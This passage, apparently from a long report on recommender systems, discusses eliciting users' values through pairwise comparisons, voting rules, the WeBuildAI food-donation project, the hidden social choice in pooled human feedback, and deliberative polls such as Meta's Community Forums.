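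These safeguards work well against fake accounts and lone zealots, but less well against real people who coordinate. Thirty colleagues at a trusted institution could probably move an obscure video far up the ranking if few others had compared it. The very active members who set the common scale also have influence beyond their voting rights.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, an average of about 19 comparisons per user and 11 per video. The typical user has probably made fewer, since in the early data a few contributors had provided most of the comparisons and the majority very few. YouTube has billions of users, and Tournesol still appeals for "a very large panel of citizens" on its Firefox add-on page, last updated in May 2026.

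It isn't clear how well the volunteers represent other people. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues guessed from similar online projects that young, technology-savvy men would be overrepresented, which seems reasonable. They considered giving more voting power to people from underrepresented groups. Volunteers also choose which videos to compare and mostly pick good ones, so the system assumes that only 15% of the videos they compare are worse than a random YouTube video.

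Tournesol shows that a working recommender can run on comparisons, but there is much less evidence that people are happier with the results. The tests in *Solidago* use simulated users, and the only feedback from real users is that several active members noticed an improvement when the new system launched.

### Aims that no single comparison reveals

Even a perfectly representative group of volunteers might be unable to express some of what they value. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that some aims concern a rule as a whole, and that questions about one case at a time can't reveal them.

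Their model starts from a decision rule, which says what to do in every possible case. A person judges rules by several priorities at once, such as helping the neediest or treating groups equally. Each priority j gives every rule a utility u_j, and has a weight for how much the person cares about it. When she compares options A and B in one case, each priority's verdict depends on a gap:

gap = u_j(rule that picks A in this case) − u_j(rule that picks B in this case)

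Both rules do the same thing in all other cases, and for some priorities the gap between the rules doesn't depend on what they do there. For example, if she wants informative videos, a more informative one is better whatever else is in the feed. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable.

Whether a choice promotes equality, however, depends on the rule's other choices. Suppose a rule has to hand out two equally good gifts, each to Ann or Ben, and the person answering the questions wants the worse-off of the two to do as well as possible. She would want Ann to get the first gift if Ben gets the second, and Ben to get the first if Ann gets the second. These preferences are equally strong, so when a question mentions only the first gift, her wish for equality has no effect on her answer.

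Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every case, a person who holds it gives the same answers as someone who doesn't, except that their answers may be more or less noisy. Any weight on the priority from zero to almost one would fit the data equally well, so neither more questions nor a better algorithm would help determine it.

The resulting rule can be nearly as bad as possible. Suppose the person puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring her family, and Ann is her sister. She answers "Ann" every time, because family is the only priority that gives her a reason to choose. The program therefore assigns all the weight to family and gives Ann everything. Judged by her own priorities, this rule falls short of the best one by 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the worst possible rule.

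Other aims do have some effect on people's answers, but a program that assumes separability will infer the wrong rule from them. Someone who wants Ann to get 55% of the gifts and Ben 45% will lean slightly towards Ann in each comparison. Flanigan and Si show that, under mild assumptions, a program can fit these answers perfectly with a rule that gives Ann everything.

A feed can run into the same problem. In a hypothetical case not taken from the paper, a Swiss video service asks a user to compare videos in French and German. She cares most about creators in the two languages getting equal exposure, but she also slightly prefers French. Each question shows one video in each language, equally good in every other way. Her wish for equal exposure gives her no reason to pick either video, because exposure depends on the rest of the feed, so she picks the French one each time. The service learns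 a positive weight for French and fills her feed with French videos. Her answers were honest, but more answers like these would only increase the service's confidence in that weight.

Defenders of comparisons can reply that the service asked the wrong questions. If it had shown her two whole feeds, one entirely in French and one evenly mixed, she would have picked the mixed one. Jahanbakhsh et al. and Popowski et al. both asked people to compare whole feeds. The service could also have told her what the rest of the feed contained, or used comparisons to judge individual videos and a separate rule to share out exposure. Flanigan and Si don't want to abandon comparisons either, and their proof covers only questions about a single case.

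Comparing whole feeds solves only part of the problem. If she wants creators in both languages to get a fair share of views across the service, she can't tell from any single feed whether they do, because her feed could be mixed while everyone else's is in French. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a system that simply gives each user the best-matching item ignores creators' interests.

### Torn or indifferent

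The other weakness is that most comparisons force people to choose. Someone may hesitate because neither option matters to her, or because both matter a great deal. Bradley–Terry treats the two cases alike because it uses only the difference between the two options' scores.

Flanigan and Si add up the weighted reasons for A (s⁺) and for B (s⁻) separately. A person is indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below one threshold. If the total is high enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻, as a share of the total, is below a second threshold, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a clear preference. With both thresholds at 0.25, she is indifferent when the reasons on each side add up to 0.05 and conflicted when they add up to 0.45. Bradley–Terry gives each option a probability of one half in both cases. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case of their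 own model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero.

Some evidence suggests that people do feel torn. Flanigan and Si re-examined 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once, such as arguing back and forth or correcting themselves. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Choosing between two cooking videos matters much less, so in a feed, indifference is probably a more common problem than feeling torn.

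To see how much forced answers matter, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five separable priorities and 40 different sets of true weights. The program assumed Bradley–Terry, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were undecided. The losses below are shares of the benefit at stake:

| When undecided, the person picks | Average loss | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
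| By the most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| The option most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, yet decisions were on average hardly any worse. This is reassuring for a feed, which makes thousands of small choices, but much less so for kidney allocation, where a single bad decision matters, or for anyone who wants to publish the weights as a statement of what people value.

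Letting people say they are undecided avoids this distortion and also speeds up learning. In the earlier example, a user prefers A to B if her weight on informativeness is more than twice her weight on entertainment. If she picks A, the program learns only that the ratio is probably above 2. If she says she can't decide, it learns that the ratio is close to 2, which is far more precise.

With both thresholds at 0.4, the program that accepted "undecided" as an answer needed about 25 questions to bring the error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum is 2. A program that required a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated users behaved exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Discarding the questions that people couldn't answer raised the error to 0.34. Letting people say *why* they were undecided made almost no difference. This suggests that one extra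 button would be enough. Tournesol's slider, which can rest in the middle, already does something similar.

These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real people might press "undecided" to get through the questions faster, which would make that answer much less informative. The program also chose its questions by active learning, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the advantage could be smaller with random questions. At the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided most of the time, the forced choices worked better.

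### Asking for priorities directly

An extra button doesn't help with aims like equal exposure. For those, Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning. A person first describes in her own words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and the program turns each aim into a formula, such as the gap between two groups' shares of exposure. She then makes comparisons and explains her reasons. The program adds any new priority that comes up and reinterprets her earlier answers using the longer list. The comparisons then have to show only how much weight each priority should get, not what she cares about.

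In the Swiss example, the program would start with her stated wish for equal exposure, so it wouldn't treat a run of French answers as a wish for an all-French feed. Comparisons of single videos can't show how much equal exposure matters to her, so the program would still need to ask another kind of question. Flanigan and Si haven't tried the procedure on real people. It would face the articulation gap that Popowski and colleagues found, since people often fail to mention things they care about. Someone would also have to define "equal exposure" numerically, and there is usually more than one reasonable definition.

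In a Dutch survey on energy policy, participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used both the points and the explanations to estimate how each person ranked values such as sustainability and economic efficiency. The two can conflict, as when someone backs a solar subsidy, which suggests they value sustainability, but writes only about saving money. In such cases the paper's methods gave priority to the written reason, and taking account of these conflicts brought the estimates closer to the judgements of human evaluators. However, the evaluators were judging other people's values, so the participants themselves might not have agreed.

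Liscio and colleagues also tested a form of active learning that first checked the explanations of people whose points and reasons disagreed most. It did about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to check, but not clearly better. So there is some support for asking people for their reasons, but less for using contradictions between reasons and choices to decide where a program should ask next.

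## Combining many users' values by voting

The methods so far mostly work out what one person wants. But even a highly personalised feed has settings that are the same for everyone. X applies the same weights to every user's predicted responses, people who never touch the controls all get the same default, and a rule that gives small creators more exposure affects everybody who posts or watches. When users disagree about such settings, the platform can't satisfy each user separately, so it has to combine their wishes.

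Platforms already treat clicks as votes when they add them up to choose a ranking. Suppose 100 heavy users click 50 times a day each and 900 light users click twice a day each (invented figures). If the company launches whichever ranking gets the most clicks, the heavy users, a tenth of the total, cast 5,000 of the 6,800 daily votes, or 74%. Users don't know that they are voting, and someone who dislikes the feed but keeps clicking counts as a supporter. The argument for a collective choice is that if platforms are going to count votes anyway, users should know what they are deciding and how much their votes count.

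### One set of ballots, three winners

A social choice rule turns many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose a video service asks its users which objective the default feed should have. It could favour videos that people find entertaining, videos that they would later call worth their time, or a diverse range of viewpoints. The users fall into three groups:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
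|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Entertainment | Worthwhile time | Diversity |
| 35% | Diversity | Worthwhile time | Entertainment |
| 20% | Worthwhile time | Diversity | Entertainment |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so entertainment wins with 45%, although the other 55% rank it last.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proposed comparing the options two at a time. Worthwhile time beats entertainment by 55% to 45% and diversity by 65% to 35%. An option that beats every other option head-to-head, as worthwhile time does here, is called a Condorcet winner.

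The Borda count gives points for each position on the ballot, here 2 for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. Worthwhile time wins again, with 45 + 35 + 2 × 20 = 120 points for every 100 voters. Entertainment gets 2 × 45 = 90, and diversity gets 2 × 35 + 20 = 90.

Some elections use an instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choice. The runoff drops worthwhile time first, and its 20% moves to diversity, which then beats entertainment by 55% to 45%. So each of the three objectives wins under at least one common rule.

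Worthwhile time seems the best choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But a feed has many slots and doesn't need a single winner. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) considers a hotel site that gives price a weight of 60%, user ratings 30% and location 10%, and argues that the combined list shouldn't just copy the price ranking. Similarly, the video service could divide a feed of 20 videos into nine entertaining ones, seven chosen for diversity and four worthwhile ones. Everyone would then get some of what they want most, but for most users, nine of the 20 videos would be the kind they like least.

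### What no voting rule can do

The example has a Condorcet winner, but some sets of ballots don't. If a third of users rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

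- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the second condition. Suppose all users rank diversity last, but 51% rank worthwhile time first and 49% rank entertainment first. Worthwhile time wins by 151 points to 149. If the 49% now move diversity to second place, worthwhile time falls to 102 points and entertainment wins with 149. Nobody has changed how they rank entertainment against worthwhile time, but the group's order of the two has reversed.

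The 49% could also make this change dishonestly, to get their favourite. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that nearly every rule has this weakness. If three or more options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, either one person decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the first example, the 35% who favour diversity could defeat entertainment under plurality by voting for worthwhile time instead.

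Arrow's theorem doesn't make every vote arbitrary. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) concludes that designers should ask which properties a voting rule preserves instead of looking for a single best rule.

For some questions, a voting rule can also remove the incentive to lie. Suppose five users vote on the weight for "worth my time" and want 0, 2, 5, 6 and 10. The average is 4.6, but the last user can raise it to 10 by asking for 37. The median is 5, and it stays at 5 however much she raises her figure. With the median, nobody gains by lying as long as each user wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests medians for a similar purpose, setting the thresholds that an AI system must meet before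 anyone deploys it.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

People can't vote on every item in a feed, but models of them can. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed this idea for self-driving cars. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that shows people a car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. Their method has four steps:

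1. **Collect.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The data contained about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people.
2. **Learn.** From each voter's answers, a program estimates how much weight that voter puts on each of 23 features, such as the number of people in danger or whether they are crossing legally. The formula is a close relative of Bradley–Terry.
3. **Summarise.** The program averages everyone's weights into one model.
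4. **Decide.** Faced with a new dilemma, the system uses the summary model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice between plurality, Borda and other voting rules doesn't matter in the last step. Given the summary model, the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This is because the third step has already combined the voters by averaging, so the only disagreement left is random variation around one average opinion. The averaging therefore settles conflicts between people, and because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it.

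In tests on the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the outcome, but the test doesn't measure whether the individual models were right. In simulations with 20 voters, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter, compared with about 14 per voter in the Moral Machine data, led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, this rose to 92.4%.

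Averaging also favours majorities. Suppose 70% of users care only about how informative a video is and 30% only about how entertaining it is, so the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the two groups disagree about which of two videos is better, the minority's choice wins only if its lead in entertainment is more than 2.3 times the other video's lead in informativeness. If leads of every size from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the minority wins 21% of disagreements, less than its 30% share of users.

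Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove that a minority in this kind of two-group case always wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and wins even less as the groups disagree more. The minority does worse still if people misreport their preferences to pull the average their way. Sometimes the groups' answers then never stabilize, and whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

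This method would be easy to apply to a feed. A ranking score is already a weighted sum, and the platform could calculate the average weights in advance, so voting wouldn't slow down the ranking. But the reasons for using it are weaker for a feed. A car has to take one action that affects everyone involved, whereas a feed can show informative videos to one group and entertaining ones to the other. Averaging therefore makes most sense for the default and for other settings that users have to share.

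### WeBuildAI

Noothigattu and a co-author, Ariel Procaccia, also worked on a project with people who had a direct stake in the result. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) describes how a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, let its community design an algorithm for distributing food. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher might handle over 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

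The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but this could mean longer drives for volunteers. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves time but favours places with less need.

**Who took part.** The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Apart from the staff, they had answered an email from the charity. Fifteen of the 23 completed all the individual sessions, which took place over a year. (Later papers that reuse the data count 18 or 19 people.)

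Lee and colleagues chose the factors the algorithm could consider from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. The eight factors were travel time, the number of clients an organisation serves, local access to healthy food, local income, the local poverty rate, the time since the organisation's last donation, the number of donations it had received in three months, and whether the food was a common type. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have prompted biased answers.

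In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation, and a program built a model of each person's views by learning weights from their answers. In the second, they wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor, and tried it on a few cases. Thirteen of the fifteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparison questions to retrain the learned model. In the third session, each person saw both models as unlabelled graphs, went through the cases where the models differed, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule.

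On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of people's answers, and the rules people wrote themselves predicted 78%. But people didn't always choose the more accurate one. One man from a recipient organisation preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case reactions. The way the researchers asked also affected what some people told them. One member of staff wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but in the comparisons she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic.

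For each donation, 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. For the eight people who left early, the system uses the models from their first session. All but one of the participants who were asked thought that votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The members of each group share its votes equally, so one member of staff has about as much influence as five people from recipient organisations.

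**How the system explains its decisions.** The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice. For each organisation, the screen highlights any factor on which it is in the top 10%, and shows its Borda score as a share of the maximum and its average rank within each group of voters. Participants liked having a person make the final decision. After seeing volunteers' models, one staff member began to doubt her assumption that they cared mainly about short drives. But a volunteer who put food access and poverty first trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff did not.

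**What changed.** Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated between March and August 2018, and compared the results:

| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
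| Median poverty rate in areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in those areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm improved both fairness and efficiency, though the charity had feared a trade-off between them. All the participants also said the process made them trust the algorithm more and see it as fairer.

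These results come from a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and Lee and colleagues had not yet tried the system in daily use. Choosing organisations at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so much of the gain in equality probably came from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories rather than from voting. However, the voting algorithm also favoured poorer areas, which random choice would not have done. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the voting algorithm with one that the staff had designed alone, which might have done just as well.

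### From food donations to feeds

The project is the best evidence that ordinary people can build models of their own values and accept a joint decision based on them. But it had advantages that a large platform would lack. The algorithm took about five seconds per donation, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't suit decisions that must be made in under a second. A platform could avoid this delay by averaging the models in advance, though that would somewhat disadvantage minorities. The project also had only eight factors, few enough for participants to understand, while a feed may depend on hundreds.

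The participants all favoured poorer areas and shorter distances, and differed mainly over how much each should count. Users of a social network may disagree even about whether political posts should be ranked higher or lower, and Lee and colleagues hadn't tested their method on a polarised group.

They thought strategic voting was unlikely, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too optimistic for a feed. A publisher of short political videos doesn't need to predict individual decisions to know that a higher weight on such videos would help it.

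A more limited kind of voting already exists in recommender research. Bachmann and colleagues describe SCRUF-D, which assigns each fairness concern to a software agent with its own preferred ranking. A voting rule then combines the agents' rankings with the recommender's. On a lending site, for example, one agent might rank loans to a particular group higher to give them more exposure. According to *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), the choice of rule matters here too, since Condorcet methods favour options with majority support while Borda also tends to help niche objectives. Experts currently choose the agents, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that each agent could represent a group of users instead.

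### The hidden vote in pooled feedback

Many AI systems learn from a pool of people's choices without any explicit voting rule. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out which rule is implicit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same features, and that the training questions resemble those the system will face. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that, for every question, randomly picks one of the people who labelled it and does what that person would have chosen.

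If one person provided 5% of the labels, the lottery draws that person 5% of the time. So whoever recruits the labellers also distributes the votes, even if unintentionally. The theorem concerns comparisons rather than clicks, but a recommender trained on pooled comparisons or survey answers would also give the most influence to the people who answer most. A feed can make this more extreme by always putting the top-scoring video first. If 70% of the answers favour one video, that video will then come first every time, instead of 70% of the time.

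One advantage of the lottery is that nobody can gain by lying when people answer consistently. A lie changes the outcome only if the lottery draws the liar, who then gets something they didn't want.

But the lottery doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose one option would give 90 people a benefit of 1 each, and another would give ten other people a benefit of 50 each. The second option has the greater total benefit, 500 against 90, but the lottery picks it only a tenth of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that drawing one participant at random, with equal chances, gave a total benefit 31% below the greatest possible on the WeBuildAI data, 26% below on a set of choices between chatbot answers, and 42% below on the Moral Machine data.

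Among the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the model with the greatest total benefit still left some worse off than if it had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore show how to maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Raising the minimum lowers the average benefit, mainly because a few people's preferences conflict with most of the others'.

### Learning how a decision-maker weighs people

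Someone has to choose between the greatest total and protection for the worst-off. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to infer this choice from past decisions. A social welfare function turns everyone's benefits into one number for the whole group. They consider a family of such functions called power means:

welfare = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

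Each u is one person's benefit, each w is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number p sets how much inequality matters. At p = 1, welfare is the weighted average. As p falls, the worst-off count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose a company can launch one of two changes. The first gives benefits of 9 and 1 to two equally large groups of users, and the second gives 4 to both. At p = 1 the first is better, by 5 to 4. As p approaches 0, the first change's score approaches the square root of 9 × 1, which is 3, so the second is better. The two tie at p = 0.5. If the company launches the first change, it is acting as though its p is above 0.5, even if its stated views on fairness imply a lower value.

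Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a program can learn p from a reasonable number of such choices, even if some of them are mistakes. If the weights are known, the number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so it roughly triples from 10 people to 1,000. If the program must also learn the weights, the number needed grows about 300-fold over the same range. Both cases require data on how much each person benefits from each option, which is what platforms find hardest to measure.

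This could help outsiders hold a company to account, since they could compare its launches with its stated principles. It could also let a platform imitate a decision-maker people trust. But it only describes how someone has been trading off people's interests, and users may want a different trade-off.

### Who writes the ballot

One objection to voting is that whoever chooses the voters, the options and the rule has already made the most important value choices. The example at the start of this section supports this, since whoever picked the voting rule could have made any of the three objectives win.

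The choice of voting rule matters less when voters agree more. With three options, if more than two-thirds of voters rank the same option first, it wins under plurality, runoff, head-to-head votes and Borda. If the platform also publishes the anonymous ballots, anyone can check what other rules would have chosen, which makes it harder to hide that a rule was picked to get a particular result.

The choice of voters is harder to check. WeBuildAI left out the people who eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the charity worked. Staff at food pantries and similar organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. The voting weights also made a large difference. They gave the charity's three staff members 46% of the votes, compared with 13% if everyone had counted equally.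 The participants set these weights themselves, which is better than having the researchers do it, but people who didn't take part had no say in them.

The objection applies most strongly to the options. No voting rule can choose an objective that isn't on the ballot. A company could offer entertainment, worthwhile time and diversity, all of which might suit its business, and leave out "help me spend less time here". The features raise the same problem. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that many people would object to Moral Machine's use of gender and profession to decide who lives, and that the data didn't include how likely each person was to be hurt.

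Bachmann and colleagues respond by asking for collective decisions much earlier and more often. They want the people affected to have a say in whether to build a system at all, what data to use, who labels it, what to optimise and when the system is good enough to release. They would also let people decide democratically how much each group's vote should count, for example through a council advised by experts. Someone would still have to set up the council, but the proposal makes it harder for one party to control every stage.

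Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests that don't depend on trusting the organiser. One is to run a system with and without a person's stated preferences, and count how often stating them leaves that person worse off. For a feed, this would show whether taking part helped users. They haven't run any of these tests yet.

Defenders of voting can fairly reply that companies already choose the options, the rule and the voters, and usually don't tell anyone. A vote at least lets people see these choices and argue about them. But a vote makes much less difference if the company can ignore the result. Lee and colleagues distinguish between using people's models as advice, which leaves the organisation in full control, and building them directly into the algorithm. A platform that holds a vote should say beforehand which it intends to do.

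## Deliberating before choosing the objective

A vote collects the opinions people already hold, but few users have had reason to form an opinion about what a feed should maximise. If a platform asks whether they want a wider range of viewpoints, many will say yes without knowing that this may leave less room for posts from friends. Those who say no may never have talked to anyone whose posts the feed currently ranks low. Supporters of deliberation therefore argue that the objective should be based on what people would want after learning about the choice and discussing it with others.

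Opinions about algorithms seem to change as people learn more about them. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes a deliberation about governments using AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help decide on parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive overall, and the organisers had a control group. The briefing may simply have been persuasive, so the later opinion was not necessarily wiser. But a poll taken only beforehand would have found less support.

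### How deliberative polling works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Its aim, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to reveal what a representative miniature of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. It has six steps:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population, traditionally 200 to 300 people for an event held in person.
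2. Everyone answers a poll about specific proposals.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board usually oversees the materials and recruits the experts, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. The moderator encourages quiet people to speak, but doesn't give opinions, correct false statements or seek agreement.
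5. Each group puts forward questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers a selection of them in front of everyone.
6. Participants answer the original poll again, so the organisers can see what changed. A control group that did not deliberate can show how much would have changed anyway.

Software can now moderate group discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that has hosted more than 30,000 people in video discussions, ideally in groups of 8 to 15. The platform runs a queue for speakers, cuts off monologues and privately prompts people who have said little, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has neglected. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on this platform without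 one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings.

A citizens' assembly also starts from a random sample, but its members write recommendations together instead of answering a fixed poll. The Tyee (2026) describes a Canadian assembly on harmful speech and false information online. Its 42 members spent more than 40 hours over 17 sessions and agreed on 43 recommendations, including a legal duty of care for social media companies. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that about 150 randomly selected EU citizens finished a similar exercise in November 2026. They made 23 recommendations on democratic life, and their topics included safe social media. Both groups addressed governments rather than a platform.

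A deliberative poll shows how many people support each option and how much discussion changed their views, which makes trade-offs easier to quantify. The advantage of an assembly is that it can propose an option the organisers hadn't thought of.

### What Meta has asked its users

Meta has done more of this kind of deliberation than any other large platform. It began in 2022 with a pilot on misleading Facebook posts about climate change that made no claim fact-checkers could disprove. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, ran three online assemblies for the pilot, with 257 users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Over three days, the users heard from experts, discussed the issue and voted on four options: inform users about such posts, reduce the posts' spread, prohibit them, or do nothing.

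All three assemblies preferred informing users. Participants generally opposed "downranking" the posts because they believed it would reduce discussion of climate change. This is the closest any of Meta's panels has come to considering how to rank a feed, but it concerned a penalty for one kind of post rather than what the feed should maximise.

When BIT asked Meta what it would do with the results, Meta listed several ways of informing people, including a tool for attaching climate information to comments. These fit the assemblies' first choice, but Meta described them as part of its ongoing efforts, so it is hard to know what Meta would have done without the assemblies.

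The first full Community Forum, as Meta calls these events, took place in December 2022 and covered bullying in virtual reality. Meta counts 6,488 participants from 32 countries. They considered 56 proposals, mostly about how far a platform's owner should police members-only virtual spaces. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, published the answers from before and after, of which these are a selection:

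| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Owners should have access to video from members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying recurs, platforms should act against the space's creator | 57% | 67% |
| Such creators should have to take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Users should get a warning on entering such a space | 76% | 85% |
| Platforms should remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |
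| Platforms should ban their creators from making more | 38% | 45% |

Participants' scores on knowledge questions also rose by about ten percentage points. But the percentages of supporters make the shifts in opinion look larger than they were. Average support for video access rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 on a 0-to-10 scale. Presumably many people started near the cut-off for counting as supporters, so a small shift took them across it.

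By June 2026, Meta listed six events:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | Misleading climate posts |
| December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | How AI agents should deal with users |
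| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Uses of AI agents (an industry-wide forum) |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | Privacy and wearable devices |

Meta was not obliged to act on any of the results. Before the 2022 forum, it promised in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any actions it took. Its example of a forum changing a product is "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta credits this feature partly to the forum on bullying. The effect was real but modest, since that forum dealt mainly with members-only spaces. By the end of the event, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

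### Deliberations about ranking

As of December 2026, no deliberation is known to have set the objective of a platform's recommender. Participants in Meta's forums were not asked what a feed should maximise. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants held on Stanford's platform up to December 2025. The nearest match is "Algorithms, Literacy", held in May 2023 with 266 participants from around the world, but Gelauff and colleagues found no published report of it. Several others were about social media more generally, such as how to regulate it for minors.

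At the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit, over 650 people from 74 countries discussed proposals for improving online information, according to the National Academies. But any attendee could join, and the organisers acknowledged that the group would not be representative.

Experts have deliberated about recommenders more directly than the public has. About 40 people from companies, universities, media and civil society helped Stray and colleagues refine their list of values. They rated how much each value mattered for a type of recommender, then discussed the values in small groups. The researchers did not try to produce a universal list. The participants already worked on such questions, and the users of a service might have weighed privacy against usefulness quite differently.

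### Ovadya's case for platform assemblies

Aviv Ovadya, who works on the governance of technology, proposed in a 2021 working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that platforms convene citizens' assemblies, which he calls platform assemblies. He argues that chief executives now make decisions about the speech of billions of people under heavy pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments. An assembly would let those people decide together without handing the power to a government.

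Ovadya doesn't think individual controls can do this. If everyone chooses their own feed, many may choose a sensational one, and even those who don't will live in the society that results. Individual choice could make such problems worse. In his 2022 talk, *Towards Platform Democracy*, he argued that people should be able to decide whether they want recommenders that help bridge social divides.

He also pointed to "hot potato issues" such as political advertising, and had been working with large platforms to start pilots on them. A company has an obvious reason to hand over a decision that will bring accusations of bias whatever it decides. This makes assemblies more realistic, but it also suggests that companies will keep control of the main feed's objective, which is closely tied to revenue. A company gives up much more by letting users choose that objective than by asking them about misleading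 climate posts.

### From a verdict to a ranking score

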